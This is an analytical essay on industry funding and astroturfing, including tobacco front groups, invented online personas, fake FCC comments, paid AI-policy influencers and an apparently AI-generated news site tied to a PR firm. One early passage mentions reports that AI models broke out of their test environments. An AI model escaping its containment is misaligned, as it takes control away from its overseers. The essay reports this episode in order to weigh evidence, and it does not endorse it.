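Adelstein told Roytburg that the agreement of some wealthy people that AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". He is right, though a donor's money can make a warning uninformative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and then an expert warns about it. If such experts give this warning 80 percent of the time when there is a danger and 20 percent of the time when there is none, the reader should raise the estimate to about 31 percent. If the expert is paid to give the warning and would give it either way, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. It should not fall below 10, because a warning that would be given either way is not evidence of safety.

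Proof that an advocate was paid to raise alarm would cancel only the weight that person's word had carried. A shared donor has a milder effect. Ten groups that depend on Coefficient Giving, or ten think tanks that depend on Altria, should count for less than ten groups that reached the same view separately. Funding can also affect which questions researchers ask and which results they publish, and it gives readers a reason to check whether the details of a proposed rule suit the donor.

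An advocate's funding doesn't matter much when other people can check the claim. The reports that AI models had broken out of their test environments came from the companies that built the models, and investigators can examine what the models did without knowing who funds Redwood Research. Forecasts are harder to assess because readers have to rely more on the forecaster's judgement. The company that pays Hubinger might lose business if people believed him, which is usually a reason to take a witness more seriously. But his estimate that the danger is above 10 percent is still one man's judgement, and it would be just as uncertain if he were unpaid.

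## Front groups, invented citizens and paid influencers

A company will usually oppose any rule, good or bad, that cuts its profits, so politicians learn little from its objection. The same objection carries more weight from a scientist or shopkeeper with no stake in the company. In a 1989 document called "The ETS Battle" (ETS is environmental tobacco smoke, or secondhand smoke), Philip Morris set out a plan to exploit this. Ulucanlar and colleagues quote its plan to talk "in a variety of voices". The company would sometimes speak under its own name, but it would also "need to speak as independent scientists, scientific groups and businessmen", and "as the smoker".

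Companies can have honest reasons for relying on other people to speak for them. A shopkeeper knows better than a cigarette maker how a display ban would affect a small shop, and might oppose the ban without prompting. Philip Morris's wording went further, because anyone who speaks *as* an independent scientist on a company's behalf misleads the audience.

The usual methods differ in how much they hide. The table lists them from the least deceptive to the most.

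| Method | What is genuine | What the audience doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed grant to a think tank | The group and usually its opinions | Little, if the group also gives the amount |
| Undisclosed grant | The group and usually its opinions | Who is paying |
| Front group | Often the members and their opinions | Who created or directs the group |
| Paid speaker | The person | Who paid for the message, and often who wrote it |
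| Invented person | Nothing | That the person doesn't exist |

Disclosure can change which methods are most deceptive. A think tank that hides a grant is more deceptive than an influencer who names the sponsor of a post. The most deceptive methods are also not always the most effective, since an invented person starts with no reputation.

### Get Government Off Our Back

Cigarette companies first tried speaking "as the smoker". They created smokers' rights groups, which gave them networks of people to mobilise against smoking restrictions, according to *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*. Many members must have been smokers with genuine complaints. But people naturally wonder who pays for a group that defends smoking, and reporters and researchers quickly found that tobacco companies had funded groups such as the National Smokers Alliance.

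In 1994 R.J. Reynolds created a group that did not appear to be about tobacco. Apollonio and Bero reconstructed its history in *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (2007), using about 200 documents, including the company's own files, and with some funding from an anti-smoking foundation. In February 1994 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it intended to regulate tobacco as a drug, and in April the federal workplace safety agency proposed an indoor air rule for workplaces that allowed smoking. In June R.J. Reynolds ran a newspaper advertisement in which a man in front of a pickup truck said he would like to get the government off his back. In the advertisement, the company predicted that after cigarettes the government would come for "liquor and fast food and buttermilk".

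In October Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin, the firm whose partner had sorted activists into four types, proposed turning the slogan into a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back. The first members were mostly tobacco growers and distributors in North Carolina. By 1995 the coalition had a new membership list of 39 national organisations, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Americans for Tax Reform. None was obviously connected to tobacco, but at least 18 had taken money from the industry, and three more were offshoots of groups that had.

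Most of these organisations would probably have opposed new regulations anyway, but the coalition deceived people about its origins. It said in its literature that civic groups had been forming all over the country in response to government waste, and never mentioned R.J. Reynolds. Organisers also said they were protecting small businesses, because larger firms "often welcome new regulations" that wipe out their competitors. They were making Yandle's argument about bootleggers on behalf of one of the largest cigarette companies in the world.

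The coalition named March 1995 "Regulatory Revolt Month" and held rallies in 12 states. The rallies let R.J. Reynolds lobbyists approach state legislators who may not have realised whom they were talking to. The company recruited a Florida senator to speak at one rally after a discussion with "no mention of tobacco". People from the coalition's member organisations also signed newspaper articles that the company had written.

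Apollonio and Bero call the coalition "an unqualified success", which is more than their evidence supports. The House of Representatives passed a freeze on new federal regulations in words that nearly matched the coalition's resolution, but Apollonio and Bero found nothing to show whether the match was deliberate. They also concede that company papers and press reports leave the coalition's influence uncertain. Their claim that a few simple questions could have exposed the coalition is better supported. Nobody seems to have asked how an unknown group could pay for rallies in a dozen states, even though its first press release named tobacco growers among its members.

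### The attack on Ignacio Chapela

On 29 November 2001, Ignacio Chapela and David Quist of the University of California, Berkeley, reported in the journal Nature that pollen from genetically modified crops had contaminated native maize in remote parts of Mexico. Biotechnology companies were then trying to persuade Mexico, Brazil and the European Union to lift restrictions on such crops.

Messages attacking the study appeared the same day on AgBioWorld, an email list with more than 3,000 scientists. "Mary Murphy" pointed out that Chapela sat on the board of the Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, and argued that Chapela was therefore not "an unbiased writer". "Andura Smetacek" falsely claimed that the paper had not gone through peer review. The next day Smetacek asked how much money Chapela took for helping with "misleading fear-based marketing campaigns". Hundreds more messages followed,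 and some senior biotechnologists wanted Berkeley to dismiss Chapela.

Murphy and Smetacek both claimed to be ordinary citizens. *The Fake Persuaders* (Monbiot, 2002) describes how the campaigner Jonathan Matthews and the journalist Andy Rowell traced them to the Bivings Group, a public relations firm that worked for Monsanto. An earlier message from Murphy's email address carried the name of a computer at a Bivings company. Public records in London and the United States showed no Andura Smetacek. She often promoted a research centre that existed only as a website, and the site's registered owner had the same name as a Bivings director. Bivings had recommended on its website that clients post messages that "present your position as an uninvolved third party".

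Bivings told Monbiot that it had "no knowledge" of either person, and Murphy told him she had "no ties to industry". A Bivings executive later admitted to the BBC's Newsnight that Murphy's email came from someone "working for Bivings" or from "clients using our services", according to GMWatch, which Matthews founded. Matthews and Rowell also traced Smetacek's messages to an internet address at Monsanto's headquarters. This is good evidence of where the messages came from, but not of who wrote them or whether anyone senior at Monsanto approved.

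Monbiot acknowledges that the study had problems. Critics objected most to its second finding, that the foreign DNA had scattered through the maize genome, because the method could produce that result by mistake. In April 2002 Nature published two critical papers and an editor's note saying that the evidence had not been strong enough to justify publication. Monbiot calls the note a retraction, although Nature never formally withdrew the study. As for the first finding, a 2005 survey detected no modified genes in maize from the same region, but a 2009 survey detected some.

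Real scientists with substantive objections might have forced the editor's note without Murphy and Smetacek. The two personas mainly added suspicion about Chapela's motives. His seat on a campaign group's board was public, so readers could take it into account, but they could not do the same with an employee of Monsanto or its public relations firm writing under a false name.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

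Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all websites and apps equally, without blocking them, slowing them down or charging them for faster delivery. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million public comments. New York's attorney general investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, in *New York Attorney General*).

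The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents a comment. The group's members included AT&T, Comcast, Charter and CenturyLink, according to Common Dreams (2021). The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. A planning document described the aim as providing "cover" for the repeal. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote to colleagues that he wanted the chairman at the time, Ajit Pai, to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

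The industry hired marketing firms to find people who opposed the rules. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* explains that most of the comments were supposed to come from people who signed up for rewards, such as discounted children's films and free trials of "male enhancement products", and saw a request to join the campaign alongside the offer. This would have been a poor way to measure public opinion even if the firms had done it. But nearly all of them made up the responses, using names and addresses they already held. One firm copied information that hackers had stolen. One comment bore the name of a New York man who had been dead for seven years.

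The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. But the companies had ignored "several significant red flags", according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. These firms had also worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns.

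Fake comments supporting net neutrality slightly outnumbered the industry's, at about 9.3 million. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them, and investigators could not find the source of the other 1.6 million, many of which gave addresses outside the United States. The Californian used made-up names, whereas the industry's contractors attributed comments to real people who had not written them, some of whom were upset to find out. Both practices made the number of comments useless as a measure of public opinion.

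### Build American AI's scripts

Industry groups can also pay real people to promote their message, which avoids the risk of inventing supporters. Axios reported that Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) offshoot of Leading the Future, promised at its launch to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups". By spring 2026 SM4, a marketing agency, was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video supporting the group's message about China. The magazine WIRED learned of the campaign when SM4 invited one of the magazine's reporters, Taylor Lorenz, to take part. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, reproduces parts of her article.

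One sample script began "I just learned that China is trying really hard" to beat the United States in AI, warned that China could get "personal data from me and my kids", and ended "I'm Team USA!!!" Some of the influencers may have honestly held that view, but "I just learned" presents an advertiser's message as the speaker's own discovery. Build American AI started with left-leaning women who posted about family life, then wanted to reach left-leaning political commentators and men. These audiences might have been wary of a message from a super PAC's offshoot.

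Two mothers who posted videos praising American AI, one of them to 412,000 followers, labelled the videos as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. The Tech Oversight Project is therefore only partly right to call the posts "undisclosed". Someone who sees "ad" on a video about using AI to organise family life would probably guess that the advertiser sells an app, not that it wants to influence AI policy.

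Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, describes what may be a larger campaign. It identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry over more than a year. Some of the articles defended selling chips to China and others attacked "AI doomers". *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) reports that posts also attacked Anthropic. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, but one was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI. That post is direct evidence of one payment, while the others are inferred from similarities between posts.

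Regulators have done little to discourage hidden payments. California's campaign watchdog investigated paid influencers who did not disclose that they were working for Tom Steyer, a billionaire candidate for governor, and closed the case without a fine (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026, *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*).

### Who was behind Acutus

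Political groups in both parties run Facebook pages that look like news outlets. Tharp (2026), in *To persuade voters, campaigns and PACs make their own news brands*, found that the Senate Republicans' main super PAC and its non-profit partner spent over $1.3 million in 90 days on advertisements from such pages. The Wire by Acutus, a website launched in December 2025, went further and apparently invented its reporters.

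In April 2026 a "Michael Chen" from the news site Acutus emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the non-profits that OpenAI had subpoenaed, to ask for a written interview. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, who could find no such journalist. Johnston then ran all 94 of the site's articles through software that detects AI writing (*The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, 2026). It classed 69 percent as entirely AI-generated, 28 percent as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human work. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code also suggested AI use, with a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer". Acutus's automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, and the site published them anyway.

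One Acutus article criticised John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns on AI safety, for saying on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. Acutus listed the clients of his unrelated video business and said it had asked them whether they would keep working with him. It was fair to criticise his remark, but contacting his clients threatened his income.

Johnston's evidence about who ran the site is weaker. Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus also quoted Hynes and published articles that suited Novus's clients. One of those clients is Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. Johnston inferred from these connections that Leading the Future might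 be using Acutus to attack its critics.

Several independent clues make the connection to Novus plausible. The link between Novus and Leading the Future relies on a client list and a shared executive, and no payment or instruction has come to light. Only about 15 percent of the articles were about AI. Others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency firms and Republican Senate candidates, so Novus could have been serving any of several clients, or advertising its own services. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the links "not a smoking gun". Johnston also had a personal stake, since he believes the same political network had set up an anonymous account to attack him.

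Johnston's headline said that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site, but others soon made stronger claims. PauseAI wrote that the trail appeared to lead back to OpenAI itself, and ten days after Johnston's article The Tech Oversight Project stated as fact that Leading the Future was behind the site. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported that by August both OpenAI and Leading the Future had distanced themselves from Acutus, which had published nothing since Johnston's article. The site had attracted almost no readers, so it probably had almost no effect on public opinion.

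### Creators who work with AI safety groups

AI safety groups also pay online creators. Videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration brought it 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, brought 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 percent of their content covered AI's effects on society, such as job losses or catastrophe.

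A sponsor that sets the subject leaves creators freer than one that supplies a script. Green, for example, says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and he has interviewed, without a sponsor, critics of AI hype. But a creator who hopes for another grant still has a reason to keep the sponsor happy.

The safety groups have been more open about their payments. ControlAI's chief executive discussed the sponsored videos with a newspaper, and the Future of Life Institute put its budget on a public application form, whereas Build American AI's campaign became known because an agency approached the wrong person. But viewers may not have seen the safety groups' disclosures, and a search of safety-funded creators as thorough as Model Republic's might also find unlabelled posts. *Pay to Say* (2026) reports that when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, offered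 TikTok influencers money to promote election candidates, 35 percent agreed without disclosing the payment. A sponsor on either side that wants viewers to know who paid will therefore have to make disclosure a condition of payment.

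## What is known about the money and its influence

Leaks, lawsuits and tax returns have revealed many industry payments to think tanks. It is much harder to establish whether the money changes what think tanks publish, because funders may choose groups that already share their views. This selection can happen alongside influence, in which the money changes what a group says.

### Tobacco money in free-market think tanks

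British American Tobacco was funding the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, by 1963, a year after the Royal College of Physicians warned that smoking caused lung cancer. Tobacco Tactics documents many later gifts. Altria funded the American Enterprise Institute from 2011 to 2018. Since 2011 it has also supported the Mercatus Center, where Adam Thierer developed his theory of technopanics. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's ties to tobacco companies go back to 1991.

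Companies also fund the networks that connect think tanks. The Atlas Network, which supports free-market think tanks around the world, has taken money from British American Tobacco, Japan Tobacco International and Philip Morris International. Altria sponsored the 2019 annual meeting of the State Policy Network, which links more than 160 American groups.

Most of the amounts are unknown. In 2019 the Guardian counted at least 106 think tanks, in about two dozen countries, that had either taken tobacco money or argued against tobacco control. The total includes groups that only shared the industry's opinions, so it doesn't measure how many received money. The known donations are often small. British American Tobacco acknowledged giving the Institute of Economic Affairs £10,000 in 2011 and £20,000 in 2012, a small part of the institute's income.

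Even a small gift to a think tank can be a good investment for a company that few people trust. Michael Prideaux, a former communications director of British American Tobacco, thought the libertarian argument "resonates among people who wouldn't normally take notice" of what the industry said.

Other corporate giving may have political motives too. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimated that 6.3 percent of charitable giving by large American companies was politically motivated. That would be 2.5 times what companies contribute each year through their political action committees. They inferred the motive from patterns, such as a company's foundation giving more in the districts of members of Congress whose committees mattered to the company. Much of that money presumably went to ordinary local charities, so the estimate doesn't show how much think tanks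 receive.

### Who opposed plain packs in Britain

The most thorough count of an industry's allies comes from the British dispute over plain cigarette packs. *Standardised tobacco packaging* (Hatchard, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) examined 422 documents from 2011 to 2013 and identified 121 organisations that opposed the rule or helped its opponents. Twelve of them made cigarettes or packaging. Among the other 109 organisations, 82 (75 percent) had a financial relationship with at least one of the big tobacco companies, and another 20 had looser ties, such as a link through a third organisation. The researchers could confirm that only one had no connection, and they lacked the information to classify the remaining six.

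The 75 percent figure includes 39 law firms, consultancies, universities and others that did paid work for the rule's opponents but did not oppose it themselves. Excluding these and the manufacturers, 66 organisations opposed plain packs in their own name, and 43 of them, or 65 percent, had financial ties to tobacco companies. Some of these ties were membership fees or donations that may have been unrelated to packaging. Six of the 13 think tanks had financial ties, a lower share than in most of the other groups.

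Few of the 43 told the public about their relationship with the tobacco industry. They mentioned it in 27 of 150 public communications, or 18 percent, and in about half of their letters to officials. Consultants and academics whom the industry had hired to write reports named the sponsor in 41 of 42 reports. But when campaigners cited those reports, they acknowledged the tobacco funding in only 6 of 20 citations in press releases and 4 of 35 in lobbying letters.

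Tobacco companies also paid for the campaigns that produced 98 percent of the roughly 428,000 postcards, form letters and petition signatures against the rule. Opinion polls found that 11 percent of the public opposed it. The signatures may all have been genuine, but officials could not have used them to tell how common opposition was.

Hatchard and her co-authors, who work in tobacco control, recommend that governments require every group in such disputes to declare its funding. They measured what organisations did and who had paid them, but did not investigate whether any group would have stayed silent or taken the other side without the money.

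### Four cases from leaks and court files

Private documents sometimes show what a payment was for. In 2000 the conservative philosopher Roger Scruton wrote a pamphlet for the Institute of Economic Affairs attacking the World Health Organization's campaign against tobacco. Two years later the Guardian published a leaked email in which Scruton's consultancy asked Japan Tobacco International to raise its monthly retainer from £4,500 to £5,500. In return, the consultancy proposed to place an article every two months in newspapers such as the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. The pamphlet had not mentioned the retainer. After the leak, the Financial Times dropped Scruton's column.

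Scruton had distrusted state interference for decades, so Japan Tobacco may not have changed any of his opinions. The company stood to gain regular articles on subjects it cared about, by a writer whose readers assumed he chose his topics himself.

The American Council on Science and Health, a New York group that often defends chemicals and processed food against health warnings, did not publish its donors' names. Mother Jones obtained its internal financial documents and published the details in 2013. Companies and large foundations supplied 58 percent of the council's donations in the second half of 2012, including $50,000 from Coca-Cola, $30,000 from McDonald's and $25,000 from Altria. The council hoped to raise $338,200 from tobacco companies in the year to June 2013.

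The council had condemned cigarettes since the 1970s, and by 2012 it was promoting e-cigarettes as a way to quit. Tobacco companies may have become interested in the council once its opinions suited them, or the council may have grown keener on e-cigarettes as it looked for donors, and the budget is consistent with either explanation.

Monsanto gave the University of Florida $25,000 in 2014 to support talks on biotechnology by Kevin Folta, a plant scientist who had said he had nothing to do with the company. The campaign group US Right to Know, which got much of its early funding from an organic food group, uncovered the grant through a public-records request. Folta replied that the money had paid for teaching, not for him. He should have disclosed the grant, but it doesn't weaken the scientific consensus he was defending, that genetically modified food is safe to eat.

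In 2015 Monsanto asked Henry Miller, a fellow of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, to write about a World Health Organization agency's finding that the weedkiller glyphosate probably causes cancer. Miller agreed on condition that he could start from "a high-quality draft", and Forbes published an article under his name that closely followed the text Monsanto sent him. Forbes took down his articles when his emails with Monsanto became public through a lawsuit in 2017. Monsanto called the article a collaboration. Miller had championed biotechnology since his years as a federal drug regulator, so the company did not need to persuade him, and the emails concern help with the writing, not a fee. Readers should still have been told that a Monsanto employee had drafted the article.

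### Why funders and think tanks agree

Think tanks usually answer questions about their funding by saying that their convictions came before the money. The American Enterprise Institute has argued that it would be a mistake for tobacco researchers to refuse tobacco companies' money, and the Mercatus Center says it has a strict policy of academic independence.

There is good evidence for this reply. Seven of the 13 British think tanks that opposed plain tobacco packaging had no known financial tie to a tobacco company, so conviction can evidently produce the same position without industry funding. Donors also tolerate a good deal of disagreement. In 2019 the Guardian reported that Google listed the Competitive Enterprise Institute among the groups receiving its most substantial contributions, although the institute opposes the kind of climate policies Google says it supports. Google replied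 that it could fund an organisation without agreeing with its whole agenda.

In other cases the money seems to have mattered. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) recount in *Hall of Mirrors* that the American Association of Pediatric Dentistry had described soft drinks as "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but began calling the evidence "unclear" around the time the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million. The association has no libertarian philosophy that would explain the change.

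Google's influence on New America, a Washington think tank, is disputed. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran the think tank's research on monopolies, praised the European Union for fining Google. Within about two months New America parted with Lynn and his whole team. Its president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, blamed Lynn's refusal to work openly with colleagues, and Google denied any involvement. The timing supports Lynn's claim that his criticism of Google led to the split, but it doesn't rule out Slaughter's explanation.

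Companies can distort a debate without changing any researcher's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose honest work happens to suit the companies' interests, and don't interfere with that work. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers doubt that a product is harmful and that each of the 100 publishes one paper a year. The doubters write 20 percent of the papers. If a company's grants let each doubter publish three papers a year, they will write 60 of 140, or 43 percent. The extra papers may also help the doubters win promotions, which would give them more say over whom universities hire.

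The think tanks' reply therefore addresses the accusation of dishonesty, but not the complaint that industry money lets some honest opinions reach far more people than others.

### Three studies of funding and content

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Review articles summarise other people's research, so their authors were mostly looking at the same evidence. Two trained assessors scored the quality of the articles without knowing who had written them or what the study was testing. Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and people with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those.

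Barnes and Bero found that only authors' ties to the tobacco industry predicted whether a review would conclude that passive smoking was not harmful, after controlling for the article's quality, topic, year and peer review. The odds of that conclusion were 88.4 times as high for authors with ties, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide because few reviews went against the pattern.

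BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a news item about the study, turned this into the claim that reviews by such authors were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. That confuses odds with probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they become enormous as the chance approaches 100 percent. Authors without ties wrote at most 77 of the reviews, and ten of those found no harm, which is at least 13 percent. Even if every author with ties had found no harm, they would have been less than eight times as likely to do so, though that is still a huge difference.

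Barnes and Bero's study can't show whether the industry's money changed authors' opinions or went to authors who already held them. It counted authors as affiliated if they were known to have received industry money or taken part in industry-sponsored events, regardless of when they formed their opinions. Cigarette companies had been seeking out sceptical scientists since the 1950s, so the industry's choice of whom to fund surely explains some of the result. Even so, a reader who knew about an author's ties could have guessed the article's conclusion fairly reliably. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

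For a study published in 2016, the Yale sociologist Justin Farrell collected 40,785 texts that 164 organisations sceptical of climate change had produced between 1993 and 2013, and used software to sort them by theme. He compared groups that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations with groups that had not. The funded groups were more likely to produce polarising texts, and over time their themes diverged from those of the other groups.

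Following the same organisations for twenty years is better than studying them at a single point in time, but it doesn't settle whether the funding or the positions came first. ExxonMobil may have picked groups that were already moving in a direction it liked, or the biggest groups, which might have written differently from the others even without its money. The Koch family had strong libertarian convictions as well as oil interests, so a grant from its foundations is not purely corporate money.

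Bertrand and her co-authors came closest to solving the problem. American agencies must publish proposed rules and invite comments, which leaves a dated record of what companies and non-profits told them. The economists matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants from the foundations of large companies. The grants were for at least $5,000, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Bertrand teaches. In the year after such a grant, the non-profit was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule that its donor had also commented on. If the chance would otherwise have been 1 percent, for example, it would be 1.76 percent after a grant.

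The study compares each pair of company and non-profit with itself at other times. A bank and a housing charity that always take an interest in the same rules would show no jump after a grant, so long-standing common interests can't explain the result. The wording of comments from a donor and its grantee was also most alike in the year after the grant, and the economists checked that the two were not using similar words to argue opposite sides.

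Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. In the first, "comments-for-sale", non-profits change what they say in return for money. In the second, "comments facilitation", a company notices that a group already agrees with it about a coming rule and gives it the means to say so. The closer wording after a grant fits the first explanation better, but a company could produce the same pattern by timing its grants well, and the economists acknowledge that their data can't rule this out.

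They point out that facilitation can also mislead regulators, because an official who does not know about the grant will take a charity's decision to comment as a sign of how much it cares about the issue. Companies understand the value of hiding their role. In 2010, a Monsanto executive wrote about material defending the company's weedkiller that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background".

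The study covers non-profits of all kinds, not just think tanks. It counts only grants from company foundations, which must list them, and leaves out money companies gave directly. The economists also found that agencies' explanations of their final rules were closer in wording to a company's comments when non-profits its foundation had recently funded also commented. That suggests the company got more attention, but an agency may repeat a company's words to reject them.

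A better test would use grants that started or stopped for reasons unrelated to the recipient's opinions. For example, a foundation might cut all its grants after a merger, or choose recipients by lottery from a shortlist of suitable groups. Researchers could then test the possible explanations by comparing what each group published before and after, using readers who did not know which groups' funding had changed.

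| Explanation for the agreement | The group's opinions after the money stops | Its output on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, and the money made no difference | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Selection, and the money paid for more work | Unchanged | Falls |
| Influence | Move away from the donor's | Could go either way |

Even this test could miss some influence, since a group hoping to win its donor back might keep saying what the donor liked. None of the three studies had grants of this kind to examine.

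### Election money from the AI industry

For AI, the public record is mostly about elections. It also shows that the amounts announced, received and spent can differ widely. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that the group had amassed $100 million. Election filings show that it had received $25 million by then, from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Brockmans gave $25 million in September.

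At the end of 2025 the network, including its non-profits, claimed to have raised $125 million, but the super PAC's filing showed $50.3 million, as NOTUS reported. Some of the difference was probably money promised but not yet given, since Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million the following February, and some may be in Build American AI's undisclosed income. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports that by early December 2026 the network's super PACs had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million of it on races, less than a third of the $125 million announced a year earlier.

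Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by November, according to Koltai, but $40 million of that went to its own affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, which then bought the advertisements. Adding the affiliates' spending to Leading the Future's total can therefore count the same money twice.

In the campaign, super PACs that wanted stricter AI rules outspent those that opposed regulation. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $44.4 million from the first group, some of it from Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, and $27.9 million from the second up to 6 November. Leading the Future, which opposed regulation, still had more than $20 million left, so the gap reflects how much it chose to spend as much as how much it had.

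The filings also show little about who ultimately received the money, because American Mission and Think Big paid their suppliers through Delaware companies. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) summarises the resulting complaint. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), each super PAC had sent more than 90 percent of its spending to one of two corporations, which were registered on the same day and listed mail centres as their addresses. By late October the two corporations had received $17.4 million and $21.3 million, Bot Mutiny reports. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The Federal Election Commission has too few members to rule on the complaint.

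When Tyler Johnston connected the network to the AI-written news site Acutus, Leading the Future said that a "third-party vendor" had used the site without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor. This statement is stronger evidence of a link than the client list Johnston started from. Outsiders could check the rest of the explanation if they knew who the vendor was.

Whether OpenAI itself is a donor is disputed. The company told WIRED that it had given no funding or other support to Leading the Future or Build American AI, and it describes the Brockmans' gifts as personal. The newsletter Obsolete, a critic of the company, cites other evidence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, "helped set up" Leading the Future, though he says he has no part in running it. In June 2026 Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message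 to a reporter, which OpenAI also denied. Leamer may have used the company's name loosely to mean its president, as congressional staff reportedly do. Build American AI could clear this up by publishing its donors.

The only large gift to Build American AI on record is $5 million from Leading the Future. Build American AI can run advertisements about named candidates without filing election reports on those advertisements if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". It then has to report only its total income and spending to the tax agency once a year.

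Innovation Council Action, another 501(c)(4) group, announced in March 2026 that it would spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no election spending in federal or state records and no advertisements on Meta or Google, only some social media posts and a YouTube video with 15 views. A spokesperson said reports of the group's spending plans were accurate. The group could have been saving its money or spending it where no disclosure rule applies, but no spending records yet confirm the $100 million.

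Meta has its own political committees, which focus on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company had committed $65 million to them, including $20 million for California. The money comes openly from the company, unlike the Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future. Totals compiled from federal filings can omit it, because candidates for state office report to state agencies.

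### AI companies' grants to think tanks

Neither these sums nor any public register shows what AI companies pay think tanks. ITIF is more open than most because it names its larger donors, but a reader can't tell whether Nvidia gave $11,000 or $1 million, or whether the money was for work on AI. Google's list of the groups it supports leaves out the same information. R Street, which publishes on technology policy and has taken money from Altria since 2014, keeps its donors secret.

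How much the public can learn about a payment depends on who makes it and who receives it. A company foundation must list every grant it makes and the amount. A 501(c)(4) group must list grants of more than $5,000 that it makes to other organisations, but not the gifts it receives. The payments from Facebook's American Edge Project to its member groups are therefore easier to trace than Facebook's own gifts to American Edge. A company that gives money directly to a think tank need not disclose it to the public. Disclosure is also slow, because with the usual extension, a group whose financial year is the calendar year can wait until November 2027 to file its return for 2026.

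These rules make comparisons of the two sides' funding unreliable. Coefficient Giving publishes the amounts of its grants, so reporters could work out its share of a Georgetown think tank's income. Nobody can do the same calculation for a think tank that AI companies fund directly. Public records will therefore show more safety money than industry money even if the sums are equal.

Academic research has a similar problem. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that technology companies are major funders of research on their own products, control most of the data, and face lenient disclosure rules. They also compare the statistical standards used in two studies involving Meta's researchers. An internal study of Facebook's benefits for well-being counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10 percent of the time. A later collaboration with outside academics, on the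 2020 election, found that people who left the platform were 2.6 percent less likely to vote for Trump. Chance alone would produce a result that large only 1.5 percent of the time, but it no longer counted as significant after the team corrected for the number of effects it had tested.

That correction is good practice, because anyone who tests enough effects will find some by chance. The complaint is that Meta's studies of benefits were tested less strictly. Different teams ran the studies, so the difference does not prove that anyone at Meta planned it.

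Economists could repeat Bertrand's study with the comments think tanks have filed on AI rules. They would have plenty of dated comments, but no dates or amounts for most of the companies' gifts.

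## What the campaigns did to policy

Companies sometimes get the law they campaigned for, but they might have got it without a campaign. Most bills fail regardless of who opposes them. Very few of the 1,065 state AI bills in the 2025 database became law, so a group that opposed them all could have claimed hundreds of victories without changing any votes.

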